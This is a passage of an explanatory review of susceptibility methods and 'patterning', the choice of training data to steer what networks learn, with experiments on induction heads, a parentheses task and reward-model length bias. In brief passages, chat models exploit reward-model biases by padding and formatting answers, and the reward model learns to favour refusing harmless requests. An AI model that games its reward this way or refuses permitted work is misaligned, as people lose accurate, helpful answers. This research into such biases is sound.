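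This formula uses only the original posterior, so researchers can estimate the response to many data shifts from one set of samples, without training on any of the shifted data.

Suppose we have three equally likely samples. The averages are 2 for the observable and 0.2 for the change in loss.

| Sample | ψ | ΔL | (ψ − 2)(ΔL − 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

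The last column averages about 0.067, so χ ≈ −0.067. The new data raise the loss most for the weights where ψ is highest, so those weights lose probability and the average of ψ falls. A positive χ would mean the average rises.

The identity is exact for the rate of change, but using it to predict a larger shift is a straight-line approximation. With n = 1,000, the predicted average is 2 − 66.7h:

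| Share of new data, h | Predicted average of ψ | Exact average of ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.933 | 1.933 |
| 1% | 1.333 | 1.425 |
| 10% | −4.667 | 1.000 |

The last prediction is impossible, since no sample has ψ below 1.

### Influence as a special case

If the observable is an output f(w) and the data shift gives more weight to one training example z, the same covariance measures the influence of z on f. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, call this the Bayesian influence function:

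BIF(z, f) = −Cov(f(w), ℓ(z, w)).

It reduces to the classical formula when the posterior is Gaussian and narrow. Let H be the Hessian of the total loss, summed over the examples, and suppose the posterior is centred on the trained weights w* with covariance H⁻¹. For a small movement d = w − w*, the output changes by about ∇f·d and the loss on z by about ∇ℓ·d. The covariance of those two changes is ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ, so

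BIF(z, f) ≈ −∇fᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ.

We can check this on the earlier model with one weight and three examples. Its total curvature is 6, so with a flat prior the posterior is a Gaussian around w = 2 with variance 1/6. The covariance between the output 10w and the loss on example A is −10/6, so the Bayesian estimate is that removing A lowers the output by 1.67, the same as the classical formula gives. The Bayesian version therefore doesn't correct the error from removing a third of the data at once.

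The two versions differ for neural networks, where flat directions leave H without an inverse and the posterior is not Gaussian. The covariance still exists if a penalty keeps the weights near w*, so Kreer and colleagues add (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² to the total loss. In the Gaussian case, this replaces H⁻¹ with (H + γI)⁻¹, the same change that Grosse and colleagues made. When the posterior is not Gaussian, the covariance also reflects the curvature of f and ℓ, which the classical formula ignores.

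### One number for each component and token

To learn about internal structure, Baker and colleagues chose an observable that belongs to one component C, such as an attention head:

ψ_C(w) = L(w) − L(w*), with every weight outside C held at its trained value.

The observable for a component is the increase in the whole network's loss when only that component's weights change. Its posterior average, multiplied by n, estimates the component's local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of complexity. The susceptibility is therefore roughly the rate at which the component's complexity changes as the data change.

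The smallest useful data shift gives slightly more weight to one token in one context, such as "Tolland" after the second "Mira". If a head helps predict "Tolland" by copying it from earlier in the text, changes to the head that raise the overall loss will usually make "Tolland" less likely too. The overall loss and the loss on "Tolland" then rise together, so their covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative, which Baker and colleagues call expression. If the head works against "Tolland", changes that raise the overall loss tend to make the token more likely, and the susceptibility is positive, which they call suppression. Both interpretations apply after subtracting the component's average over all tokens.

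The full procedure is as follows:

1. Start at the trained weights and repeatedly take a noisy gradient step, w ← w − (ε/2)[n∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise, where ε sets the step size and the noise has variance ε. The first term pulls the weights towards low loss, the second pulls them back towards w*, and the noise keeps them moving. If the steps are small and the run is long, the weights it visits should approximate the posterior near w*.
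2. Make one such run for each component, moving only that component's weights, and another run in which all the weights move.
3. At each saved point, record the overall loss and the loss on every chosen token.
4. Compute the susceptibility of each component to each token.
5. Arrange the results in a response matrix, with a row for each token and a column for each component, and put the columns on a common scale.
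6. Take the matrix's singular value decomposition, which splits it into a sum of simpler tables. Each of these pairs one pattern across tokens with one pattern across components.

Here is a made-up response matrix for two heads:

| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing bracket | 2 | 2 |
| Start of a word | −2 | −2 |
| Repeated name | −1 | 1 |
| End of a word | 1 | −1 |

The decomposition has two parts. In the first, with strength 4, both heads respond alike, and the contrast is between closing brackets and the starts of words. In the second, with strength 2, the heads respond in opposite ways, and the contrast is between repeated names and the ends of words. The share of the variance goes with the square of the strength, so the parts account for 80% and 20%. From the second part we would infer that head 1 helps to predict repeated names and head 2 works against them. (Wang and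 Murfet's method for choosing training data inverts a matrix of this kind.)

### Finding the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues applied the procedure to a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. The model was trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen kinds of text, including code, patents, emails and court opinions, and analysed the two layers separately.

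The first part of the decomposition explained 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. All the heads responded in the same direction, with starts of words and spaces on one side and ends of words, closing brackets and repeated pairs of tokens on the other. This pattern seems to reflect how the network divides text into words, but it doesn't distinguish one head from another.

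The second part separated the heads of the induction circuit, which earlier work on this network had identified by other means, from all the other heads. Among the tokens, it contrasted repeated pairs with the ends of words. The induction circuit tended to express the repeated pairs, while the other heads tended to suppress them. The same separation appeared in four networks trained with different seeds, although the circuit used different heads in each.

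This is good evidence that the method can recover a real circuit without anyone specifying what to look for. However, the second part explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second layer, and the researchers already knew which heads belonged to the circuit. Without that knowledge, they would have found it harder to tell that such a small effect mattered. The third part was even smaller and less clearly connected to heads that match brackets.

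If the straight-line theory holds, the average response to individual code tokens should predict the response to mixing in code as a whole. Across heads and kinds of text, the two had a correlation of 0.96 and a slope of 9.8, close to the 10 that the theory predicts. But susceptibilities were almost uncorrelated with the change in a token's loss when the researchers ablated the head. Baker and colleagues take this to mean that susceptibilities contain new information, though it also means that ablation, the usual causal test, does not confirm them token by token.

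### Watching structure develop

A response matrix describes the network at a single checkpoint. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) computed response matrices throughout the training of the same small network. They plotted each token as a point, placing tokens with similar responses close together.

At step 900, the direction shared by all the heads explained 98.8% of the variance, and different kinds of token were mostly mixed together. Responses to repeated pairs began to grow around step 2,000 and grew quickly from shortly before step 10,000. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the tokens in these pairs visibly separated from the rest. This timing supports the method, because other measures had already shown that the induction circuit forms over roughly the same period.

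In the pictures, some of the spaces also split off from the other tokens and formed a structure that nobody had reported in this network. Wang and colleagues call it a "spacing fin". It contains spaces that follow other spaces, and those with more spaces before them lie further out along the fin. The number of preceding spaces is useful for predicting code, since programmers indent with runs of spaces. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network has developed a way to count spaces, possibly spread over many heads, but they don't explain how it works. Their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, often makes each space a separate token, so a network with a different tokenizer might not develop the same structure.

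The overall layout was similar in all four networks. UMAP, the method used to draw the pictures, can distort distances, so Wang and colleagues relied on large-scale features and checked them against average responses for each kind of token.

### Clusters in a larger model

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed responses for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M. They linked each token to the 45 with the most similar responses, then searched for groups with many links inside and few leading out. They found 510 of these clusters. A language model described each one, and the researchers reviewed the descriptions. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members.

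The clusters often reflect what a token does rather than which token it is. An asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics, as is an opening bracket after a function name from one before a multiple-choice option. Conversely, the letters h, u, y, o and w share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign.

Gordon and colleagues explain this with a decomposition of the training distribution. Imagine a table with a row for every context and a column for every possible next token, filled with the probability of each token in each context. Its singular value decomposition gives modes, the same kind of data pattern that Saxe and colleagues used for linear networks. The response to a token in its context is then

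χ = Σₘ sₘχₘ − a constant,

where the sum runs over pairs of modes. The number sₘ is how far the m-th pair accounts for this token in this context, and χₘ is the network's response to that pair. The first depends only on the data, while the second depends on the network.

If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, they have similar values of sₘ and should get similar responses. If the network has not learned a distinction, the corresponding χₘ will be close to zero, and the tokens will still cluster together even though they differ in the data. The same measurement can therefore reflect both the data and the weights. Nobody can compute the full table for real text, so any match between a particular cluster and a particular mode remains a hypothesis.

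As an independent check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with sparse autoencoder features and found a match for 259 of the 510 (50.8%). A cluster matched if some feature was unusually active on its tokens and not on tokens from other clusters. The features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, because suitable ones for Pythia-14M weren't available. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact figure, since several features can be active on one token while each token belongs to at most one cluster. The comparison suggests that the two methods pick up some of the same regularities. It doesn't show that the unmatched clusters are wrong, or that the model uses the matched ones in its computations.

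Tokens from the same cluster also responded similarly to one another in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Gordon and colleagues found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, when they searched the larger models directly. Larger models presumably don't contain less structure, and the researchers list harder sampling as one possible reason for the lower count.

### A prediction about training data

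Most of these results describe a trained network or agree with something already known. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* goes further by using susceptibilities to predict which data would help a network learn, then retraining the network to test the predictions.

Researchers trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to predict 16-by-16 grids, one square at a time from the bottom row upwards. They made each grid by filling every square with a fixed probability between 35% and 60%, and kept it only if an unbroken path of filled squares joined the bottom to the top. To produce such grids, the network has to recognise critical squares, which must be filled for any path to reach the top.

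The susceptibility to a change in density, counting only the loss on critical squares, was positive throughout training and larger for sparser grids. The researchers inferred that sparse grids are better for learning about paths. They then trained new networks on data weighted towards sparse or dense grids, and had them complete half-finished grids from the original mixture. As predicted, the networks trained on sparser grids learned to build connected paths sooner, and those trained on denser grids learned later.

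Neither the loss nor the size of its gradient gave the same prediction. A comparison of gradients came closer but was less clear. The susceptibility over all the squares did not help either, because it mainly reflected how well the network fitted the range of densities in its training data. The researchers had to understand the task well enough to identify the critical squares before the method was useful.

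A second experiment used a network that predicts the motion of 64 particles falling and colliding in a box. The data shift gave more weight to moments with large collision forces. Early in training, the attention heads' susceptibility was positive, meaning that more collisions would raise their average loss. It turned negative as the network's errors on colliding particles fell rapidly. The susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat, so measuring only that would not have revealed the change.

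### What is uncertain about the sampling

Every susceptibility is estimated from samples of the posterior near the trained weights, and it is hard to tell whether those samples represent the posterior well. Successive noisy steps give similar weights, so a few hundred saved points contain less information than the same number of independent samples. Researchers usually run the sampler several separate times to reduce this problem. Kreer and colleagues note that the standard guarantees for this kind of sampling may not hold for neural networks, whose many flat directions make the posterior hard to explore.

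The settings also affect what the sampler measures. Researchers replace n in the first step of the procedure with a number that is usually far smaller than the number of training examples. This number and γ together determine how far from the trained weights the sampler moves. Across their experiments, Kreer and colleagues used values from 10 to 2,000 for this number and from 300 to 50,000 for γ. More computing time reduces random error, but it doesn't help researchers decide which neighbourhood is the right one.

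The choice of method may affect whether an example seems to help or hurt. When Kreer and colleagues measured how training images influenced the recognition of a lemon, their method and EK-FAC gave images of oranges opposite signs. The researchers suggest that both could be right at different scales, since oranges might help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another.

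Their retraining tests show how much the setting matters. For an image classifier with 2 million parameters, the Bayesian influence function predicted the effects of training on random subsets about as well as EK-FAC, and the results were stable over a wide range of settings as long as the loss levelled off during sampling. For Pythia-14M, fine-tuned on encyclopedia text, the results depended heavily on the settings, and the best ones they could find still did worse than simpler methods:

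| Method | Correlation with retrained models | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian influence function | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Comparing gradients, ignoring curvature | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| EK-FAC | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to immature sampling methods and expect to close it. They may be right, but even 0.22 is a weak correlation. In the image experiments, the scores of the main methods also rose and fell together from seed to seed. They acknowledge that influence functions in general may fail to capture the effects of individual examples.

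The studies of internal structure have tested the sampling less directly. Baker and colleagues repeated their analysis with ten different selections of tokens and got nearly the same decomposition, but this tests the choice of tokens, not the sampling of weights. The agreement between four separately trained networks is more reassuring, since random sampling errors would be unlikely to pick out the induction circuit every time. A bias from the shared settings could still affect all four. The researchers who studied physical data chose their settings by checking that the loss rose, levelled off and stayed steady during sampling, without looking at the susceptibilities. This guards against choosing settings to get a preferred result, but they did not systematically test whether other reasonable settings would have changed the result.

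Like influence functions, these susceptibilities don't account for the possibility that a network trained from scratch on the changed data could end up in another basin, and better sampling would not remove this limitation.

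## Can training data be chosen to produce a given generalisation?

Patterning uses susceptibilities in reverse. A researcher chooses a change in structure, solves for the change in data that should produce it, and trains a new network on the altered data.

### The patterning equation

Let μ be the list of posterior averages of the chosen observables, and let h be the list of weights on the tokens in the training data. For small changes, the response is approximately linear:

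dμ = χ dh.

Here χ is the response matrix, turned on its side so that it has a row for each observable and a column for each token. (The equation leaves out a constant factor, which affects only the scale.) Wang and Murfet solve it for the data:

dh = χ† dμ,

where χ† is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse. They call this the fundamental equation of patterning. An ordinary inverse doesn't exist, because there are usually far more tokens than observables, and many different changes to the data would have the same effect on μ. The pseudo-inverse picks the smallest of these, meaning the one with the lowest sum of squared changes. Ridge regression makes the same choice among weights as its penalty shrinks to zero.

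It is easiest to follow the calculation one mode at a time. The singular value decomposition writes χ as a sum of terms σₘuₘvₘᵀ, where vₘ is a pattern across tokens and uₘ is the matching pattern across observables. If we change the data along vₘ, the structure moves along uₘ, by σₘ times as much. The pseudo-inverse reverses each of these steps:

χ† = Σₘ (1/σₘ)vₘuₘᵀ, summed over the modes with σₘ > 0.

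We split the target into the structural patterns uₘ, divide each part by its strength σₘ, and change the data along the matching vₘ.

The made-up response matrix for two heads had one mode of strength 4, in which both heads respond alike, and one of strength 2, in which they respond in opposite ways. Here are the data changes for three targets:

| Target for heads 1 and 2 | Closing bracket | Start of a word | Repeated name | End of a word |
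|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | +1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 and −1 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| +1 and 0 | +1/8 | −1/8 | −1/4 | +1/4 |

Moving the heads in opposite directions requires changes twice as large, because that mode is half as strong. The last target is the average of the other two, and its solution is the average of their solutions.

Reweighting the training data cannot produce every change we might want. Suppose a third head responds to every token in the training set exactly as head 1 does. No reweighting can then raise head 1 without also raising head 3. If we request that change anyway, the pseudo-inverse gives the nearest achievable result, which raises both heads by half the requested amount. If we request that head 1 rise and head 3 fall by the same amount, it gives no change. This limit could come from the data as well as from the network, since other text might affect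 the two heads differently, but reweighting can only use text that is already in the training set.

Weak modes cause a more practical problem, because dividing by a small σₘ also magnifies any error in estimating it, as Elliott and Murfet (2026) point out in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*. If a mode's true strength is 0.1 and the sampler estimates 0.05, the data change along that mode will be twice as large as it should be. They recommend replacing 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ), which is ridge regression again. With λ = 0.01, the estimated strength gives a multiplier of 4 and the true strength gives 5, so the error matters much less. However, the correction is then smaller than the exact equation requires, even when the estimate is perfect.

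A change to the data that is small enough for the linear approximation to hold may be too weak to alter what a network learns. Elliott and Murfet note that both original experiments took only the direction of the change from the equation. Wang and Murfet chose its size separately.

### Strengthening and suppressing the induction circuit

The first experiment used the 3-million-parameter language model in which Baker and colleagues had found the induction circuit in the second mode of the response matrix. If the target is that mode's structural pattern, the equation reduces to dh ∝ v₂, so no inversion is needed. Wang and Murfet could give tokens more or less weight according to their place in the matching data pattern.

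They measured the response of all 16 heads to each token and combined the 16 numbers into one score, the token's position along the second mode. Tokens that the network could predict by copying tend to have strongly negative scores. In a biology abstract about an enzyme, for example, rare technical terms had such scores only from their second appearance onwards. Wang and Murfet then turned each score into a weight on that token's loss during training:

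| Token's score | Suppressed | Baseline | Doubled | Quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Above 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

They trained four networks in each condition for up to about 20,000 steps, well past the point where the circuit normally forms. To save computing time, they scored only enough text for about 4,000 steps and reused it.

With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and the heads' responses to repeated pairs were about a tenth of their usual size. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed sooner and followed the induction pattern more strongly. The baseline networks usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

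Suppression worked better here than in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, who could delay induction heads but not prevent them, though the comparison is loose because the networks differ. A likely reason is that Wang and Murfet removed the pattern token by token, wherever it occurred, and kept the rest of each passage. This fits their argument that one mode is usually spread over very many examples, so filtering out whole documents may not remove it.

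The intervention also changed the suppressed networks' responses to parts of words, ends of words, numbers and opening brackets. These side effects are unsurprising, because the data pattern contrasted repeated pairs with word endings, and the structural pattern contrasted the induction circuit with the rest of the network. In the amplified networks, the final responses were mostly close to the baseline.

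Wang and Murfet also took one network from each condition and compared their losses on the original, unweighted text. The baseline had the lowest loss and the suppressed network the highest. The two amplified networks were therefore worse than the baseline at predicting ordinary text, even though their induction heads formed earlier. Strengthening a circuit does not necessarily improve a network's predictions, and the equation can be used to find data for a chosen target whether or not that target is an improvement.

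### Would a simpler change to the data have worked?

Someone who knows what an induction head does could guess which tokens to suppress. The training method in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) follows a simple rule of this kind, ignoring the loss on every token that a language model could predict correctly by copying what followed an earlier match in the text. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training data and can be found by searching for repeated pairs, without sampling weights. Wang and Murfet did not compare their scores with such a rule, so we don't know whether the susceptibilities improved on it.

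Some of Wang and Murfet's additional experiments relied on inspection alone. The same network has a "spacing fin", a structure that orders spaces by how many other spaces come before them. When they reduced every run of spaces in the training text to a single space and trained a new network, the fin lost its orderly shape. They then tried to produce a fin for a different token, the closing curly bracket, by replacing it half the time with a run of up to 50. A network trained on this text developed a fin that ordered the brackets by how many came before them, and its loss on the original text was nearly the same as the original network's.

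These results support the premise that changes to the data produce predictable changes in structure, and creating a structure is stronger evidence for this than destroying one. But the results also slightly weaken the case that the equation is needed, because the researchers chose both edits by looking at a plot.

A later study, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), applied patterning to a 9-billion-parameter model. It did include a comparison with a simpler method, reweighting based only on text length.

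### Choosing between Equal-Count and Nested

The equation is needed more in the parentheses task, where it is much less obvious which training strings would favour one rule over the other. Both rules have the same loss on the permitted strings, so the posterior should favour the one with the lower LLC. To favour Nested, we need data that lower Nested's LLC, raise Equal-Count's, or both.

Wang and Murfet use one observable per solution, whose posterior average estimates that solution's LLC up to a constant factor. The response matrix therefore has two rows, χ_N for Nested and χ_EQ for Equal-Count, each with one entry per training string. A positive entry means extra weight on the string makes the solution more complex. The target is dμ = (−ε, +ε), a small decrease for Nested and an equal increase for Equal-Count.

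With two rows that are not multiples of each other, the pseudo-inverse is χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹. Write a = χ_N·χ_N, c = χ_EQ·χ_EQ and b = χ_N·χ_EQ. The 2-by-2 table χχᵀ has a and c on its diagonal and b in the other two places. Its inverse has c and a on the diagonal and −b elsewhere, all divided by ac − b². Applying this to the target gives

dh = ε[(a + b)χ_EQ − (b + c)χ_N] / (ac − b²).

If the two rows have the same length, then a = c and the formula simplifies to

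dh = ε(χ_EQ − χ_N) / (a − b).

The change in each string's weight is then proportional to the susceptibility gap, χ_EQ − χ_N. Wang and Murfet also assume that b = 0, but equal lengths are enough. Here is a made-up example with three strings and ε = 1:

| String | χ_N | χ_EQ | Gap | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | −3 | −1/3 |
| B | −1 | 2 | 3 | +1/3 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

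String C makes both solutions simpler by the same amount, so its weight doesn't change. The new weights lower Nested's average by 1 and raise Equal-Count's by 1, as intended.

### From measurements to strings

To apply this, Wang and Murfet took 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained and measured each one's response to 1,024 random training strings. They averaged the responses of the three networks that most often gave Nested's answer on the omitted strings, and separately averaged the responses of the three that gave it least often. They then looked at the strings where the two averages differed most, in either direction.

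The strings that were harder for Nested were mostly "almost nested", meaning a correctly nested string followed by two extra closing brackets, such as `(())))`. The strings at the other extreme were correctly nested and had no pattern that the researchers could describe, so they used the False strings, which were nearly as extreme. In these "almost equal" strings, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, and the running depth spends at least as long below zero as above it, as in `))((((`, with depths −1, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

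Strings of both kinds have unequal counts, so both rules label them False, and neither kind includes any of the omitted strings. Judging by the measurements, adding almost nested strings would make a network less likely to learn Nested, though someone might well have added them expecting near misses to teach the rule more precisely.

Wang and Murfet didn't apply the computed weights directly. They wrote programs to generate more strings of each kind and built two new training sets:

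- For the almost nested set, they removed 36,600 of the 100,000 original False strings and added two copies each of 18,300 almost nested ones.
- For the almost equal set, they removed 67,100 of the False strings and added four copies each of about 19,000 almost equal ones.

They then trained 100 networks on each set and another 100 on the original data, using ten seeds and ten orderings of the examples. They scored each network by how often it answered False on the omitted strings, so a network that follows Nested scores 1 and one that follows Equal-Count scores 0. Separately, they estimated the LLCs of 15 of the existing networks on each dataset.

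| Training data | Intended effect on LLC | Measured effect on LLC | Mean OOD accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | Higher for Nested | Higher for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | Higher for Equal-Count | Lower for both, especially Nested | 0.497 |

As designed, the almost nested data made Nested more complex and left Equal-Count's complexity unchanged, and all 100 new networks learned Equal-Count. This is fairly strong evidence for the reasoning that links measured susceptibilities to the LLC, and the LLC to the rule that gradient descent finds. It also supports the hypothesis that gradient descent and Bayesian inference favour similar solutions, at least in small networks on this task.

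The almost equal data moved behaviour in the intended direction, but much less than the almost nested data did. The mean score was 0.497, far from the 1 that a developer who wanted Nested would hope for. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to how common each kind of string already was. Among 100,000 random strings, about 500 are almost nested and about 3,700 are almost equal, so the almost nested set was a much larger change relative to the original data. The starting point probably matters too, because the almost nested data pushed networks towards Equal-Count, the rule that most networks trained on the original data already followed.

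### The right result by the wrong route

Wang and Murfet meant the almost equal strings to make Equal-Count more complex. Instead, the LLC fell for both kinds of network, and fell much further for those that follow Nested. The difference in LLC still changed in Nested's favour, so the retrained networks shifted towards Nested as hoped, but through a different mechanism from the one intended.

They suggest that the change was too large for a linear approximation, which is plausible because they removed about a third of the training set. But the almost nested set replaced 18% of the data, and its effects on the LLC had the predicted pattern.

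Another possible explanation doesn't require the approximation to fail. Ranking strings by the gap ignores how the gap arises. A string that raises Equal-Count's LLC by 4 and leaves Nested's unchanged has a gap of 4, but so does one that lowers Equal-Count's by 1 and Nested's by 5. Adding strings of the second kind would produce what Wang and Murfet observed. They describe the selected strings as having high susceptibility for Equal-Count, which is evidence against this explanation. But the thousands of strings they added only had to match a description of the selected ones, and may not have had the same susceptibilities. Measuring the added strings' susceptibilities directly and repeating the experiment with smaller doses would help distinguish the two explanations.

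The anomaly is a reason not to judge this method of controlling generalisation by behaviour alone. The retraining results look like a success in both directions, and only the separate LLC measurements revealed that one of the two interventions had not done what its designers expected. That error still pushed generalisation in the intended direction, but a similar one elsewhere might not.

The experiment also depended on knowing where the rules disagree. The new training sets contain no omitted strings, but Wang and Murfet used those strings to decide which existing networks represented Nested and which Equal-Count. The method therefore only partly solves the harder version of the task. It can steer a network without showing it the disputed cases if researchers already have networks of both kinds and can tell them apart.

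### The cost of the measurements

Wang and Murfet measure computation in forward passes, each of which runs the network once on one passage of text. They count a backward pass, which computes gradients, as three forward passes.

| Task | Forward passes | Compared with training once |
|---|---|---|
| Training the small language model | 15 million | 1 |
| Measuring one checkpoint for a plot | 40 million | About 3 times |
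| Scoring the data for the induction experiment | 7.7 billion | About 500 times |

The last figure is so high because the experiment needed a score for every training token, and each score is a covariance over many samples of the weights. With 16 heads, four sampling runs per head and 300 saved points per run, the network has to process each passage about 19,200 times. The measurements also require a trained network, so the researchers have to train once, measure and train again.

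They expect measurement to take less compute relative to training as models get larger. If developers increase the training data in proportion to the model's size, training compute grows with the square of that size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed number of tokens in a fixed number of components grows only linearly. On those assumptions, measuring a model 500 times larger would take about as much compute as training it. But if every training token needs a score, the number of measurements grows with the training data and the advantage disappears.

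Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities, so that they need to measure only some of the tokens. They also hope to adjust the data during training instead of fixing it at the start, perhaps only in the short periods when a structure is forming. Their experiments tested neither idea. There was another way to save effort in the parentheses task, where measuring 1,024 strings was enough to suggest what kinds to add. That worked because a person could recognise the patterns, though even there the most extreme strings on one side fit no clear description.

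### From controlling structure to controlling behaviour

Wang and Murfet see patterning as a possible tool for AI alignment. If training favours an undesirable solution, such as the policy of heading for the corner instead of the cheese, because it is simpler, developers could look for training data that make it more complex. They also imagine stating safety requirements as constraints on internal structure, such as that no component should respond to patterns of deception in the data. The equation would give the data changes that come closest to meeting those constraints.

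They describe these uses as prospective, and a large gap remains between the experiments and such uses. An induction head has a simple, well-understood function, and the two parentheses rules have exact definitions, but nobody has a comparable description of honesty in a language model. A network whose components don't respond to deceptive text might be bad at recognising deception rather than honest. The networks in which induction was suppressed show, on a small scale, that removing a response can also remove a useful ability.

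Wang and Murfet say that further study is needed on whether observables of this kind track the behaviour that matters for safety. In the parentheses task, they could check this by testing the retrained networks on the omitted strings. For a constraint on deception, developers would need an independent test of whether the new model deceives people, including in situations unlike those they used to choose the data.

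## Does this work on models of practical size?

The first patterning experiments used a language model with 3 million parameters and small networks trained on brackets. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues apply the method to Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model about 3,000 times as large, to reduce a well-known bias towards long, heavily formatted answers.

### Reward models and their bias

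Developers often train chat models on people's judgements of the models' answers. People can't judge millions of answers, so developers first train a reward model to score answers. They then train the chat model to produce answers with high scores.

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, an answer that someone chose and an answer that they rejected. If r is the score, the model's probability that the chosen answer y⁺ beats the rejected answer y⁻ is

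σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss 0.13.

Wang and colleagues cite figures showing that people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs in open datasets. Length therefore helps predict people's preferences, but reward models rely on it far more than this mild imbalance would justify. A chat model can then raise its score by writing more or adding bullet points, without being more correct.

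RM-Bench, a test with 1,327 prompts, measures this bias. It has good and bad answers to each prompt in three styles, and compares them in every combination:

| | Bad answer is short | Bad answer is detailed | Bad answer is detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer is short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Good answer is detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Good answer is detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

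A reward model unaffected by style would be about equally accurate on all three splits. After ordinary training, Gemma 2 9B scored the good answer higher in 87.6% of Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of Hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

### From a benchmark to weights on the data

Wang and colleagues used 74,508 preference pairs from a public dataset called Skywork. They proceeded as follows:

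1. They trained an ordinary reward model on the pairs.
2. They sampled weights near the trained ones and measured how extra weight on each pair would change the average loss on each RM-Bench split.
3. They set a target of (+2, −1, −2) for the Easy, Normal and Hard losses. Style helps on the Easy split, so a model that relies on it less should do worse there.
4. They used the patterning equation to calculate a weight for every pair.
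5. They trained a new reward model from the original Gemma with these weights, using five seeds.

About 5.3% of the weights were negative. For those pairs, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers and dropped the minus sign. This is only a rough substitute, because if the model scores the originally chosen answer higher by f, training on the swapped pair weakens that preference eᶠ times as strongly as the negative weight would, or about seven times as strongly when f = 2.

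They also tried a finer target, which sets separate Easy, Normal and Hard losses for five kinds of prompt. Here are the average accuracies, with RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, in the last row:

| Test | Original data | Three-loss target | Fifteen-loss target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
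| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With the three-loss target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. The new model is much less biased but no better at judging answers in the same style. The reduction in bias could be worthwhile, since a chat model in training will exploit any bias in its reward model. However, Wang and colleagues did not train a chat model with the new reward models, so we don't know whether the chat model's answers would improve.

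The averages also hide large differences between kinds of prompt:

| Kind of prompt | Easy, before and after | Hard, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Harmful requests | 99.1% → 92.8% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 96.3% → 52.2% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

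The gap between Easy and Hard almost disappeared for chat and hardly changed for code. It reversed for harmless requests that look harmful, where the model now did much better when the good answer was the plainer one.

### Tracing a side effect to 2,112 pairs

Some harmless requests look harmful, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. A good response answers the question rather than refusing. Refusals tend to be short, so a general bias against length could make a reward model score them higher.

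Wang and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I cannot help" to find training pairs of the same kind. They found 2,112 in which only the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer had more than twice as many words. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. 27% of them had negative weights, so the new model was trained to treat the refusal as the better answer in those pairs.

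Pairs with the same length imbalance but no refusal had an average weight of 0.56, so length accounts for about 60% of the reduction.

The researchers then set the weights of the 2,112 pairs back to 1 and trained again. This time, Easy accuracy on these prompts fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, so under 3% of the training pairs had caused about two-thirds of the original drop. The gain on Hard was slightly larger than before, at 14.6 points, and the loss on RewardBench 2 was the same.

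This is good evidence for the diagnosis, and it shows a practical benefit of intervening through the data. Each weight belongs to a pair that a person can read, so researchers can look for the cause of a side effect and test their explanation by retraining.

The fifteen-loss target avoided most of this problem without the manual correction. Easy accuracy on the same prompts fell by only 1.7 points. But the target required swapping the answers in 18.1% of pairs, and it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. It also reduced the weight of a large group of pairs that looked useful to the researchers, because those pairs helped more on Easy than on Hard. Discarding useful data might explain some of the drop on RewardBench 2.

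### Is length enough?

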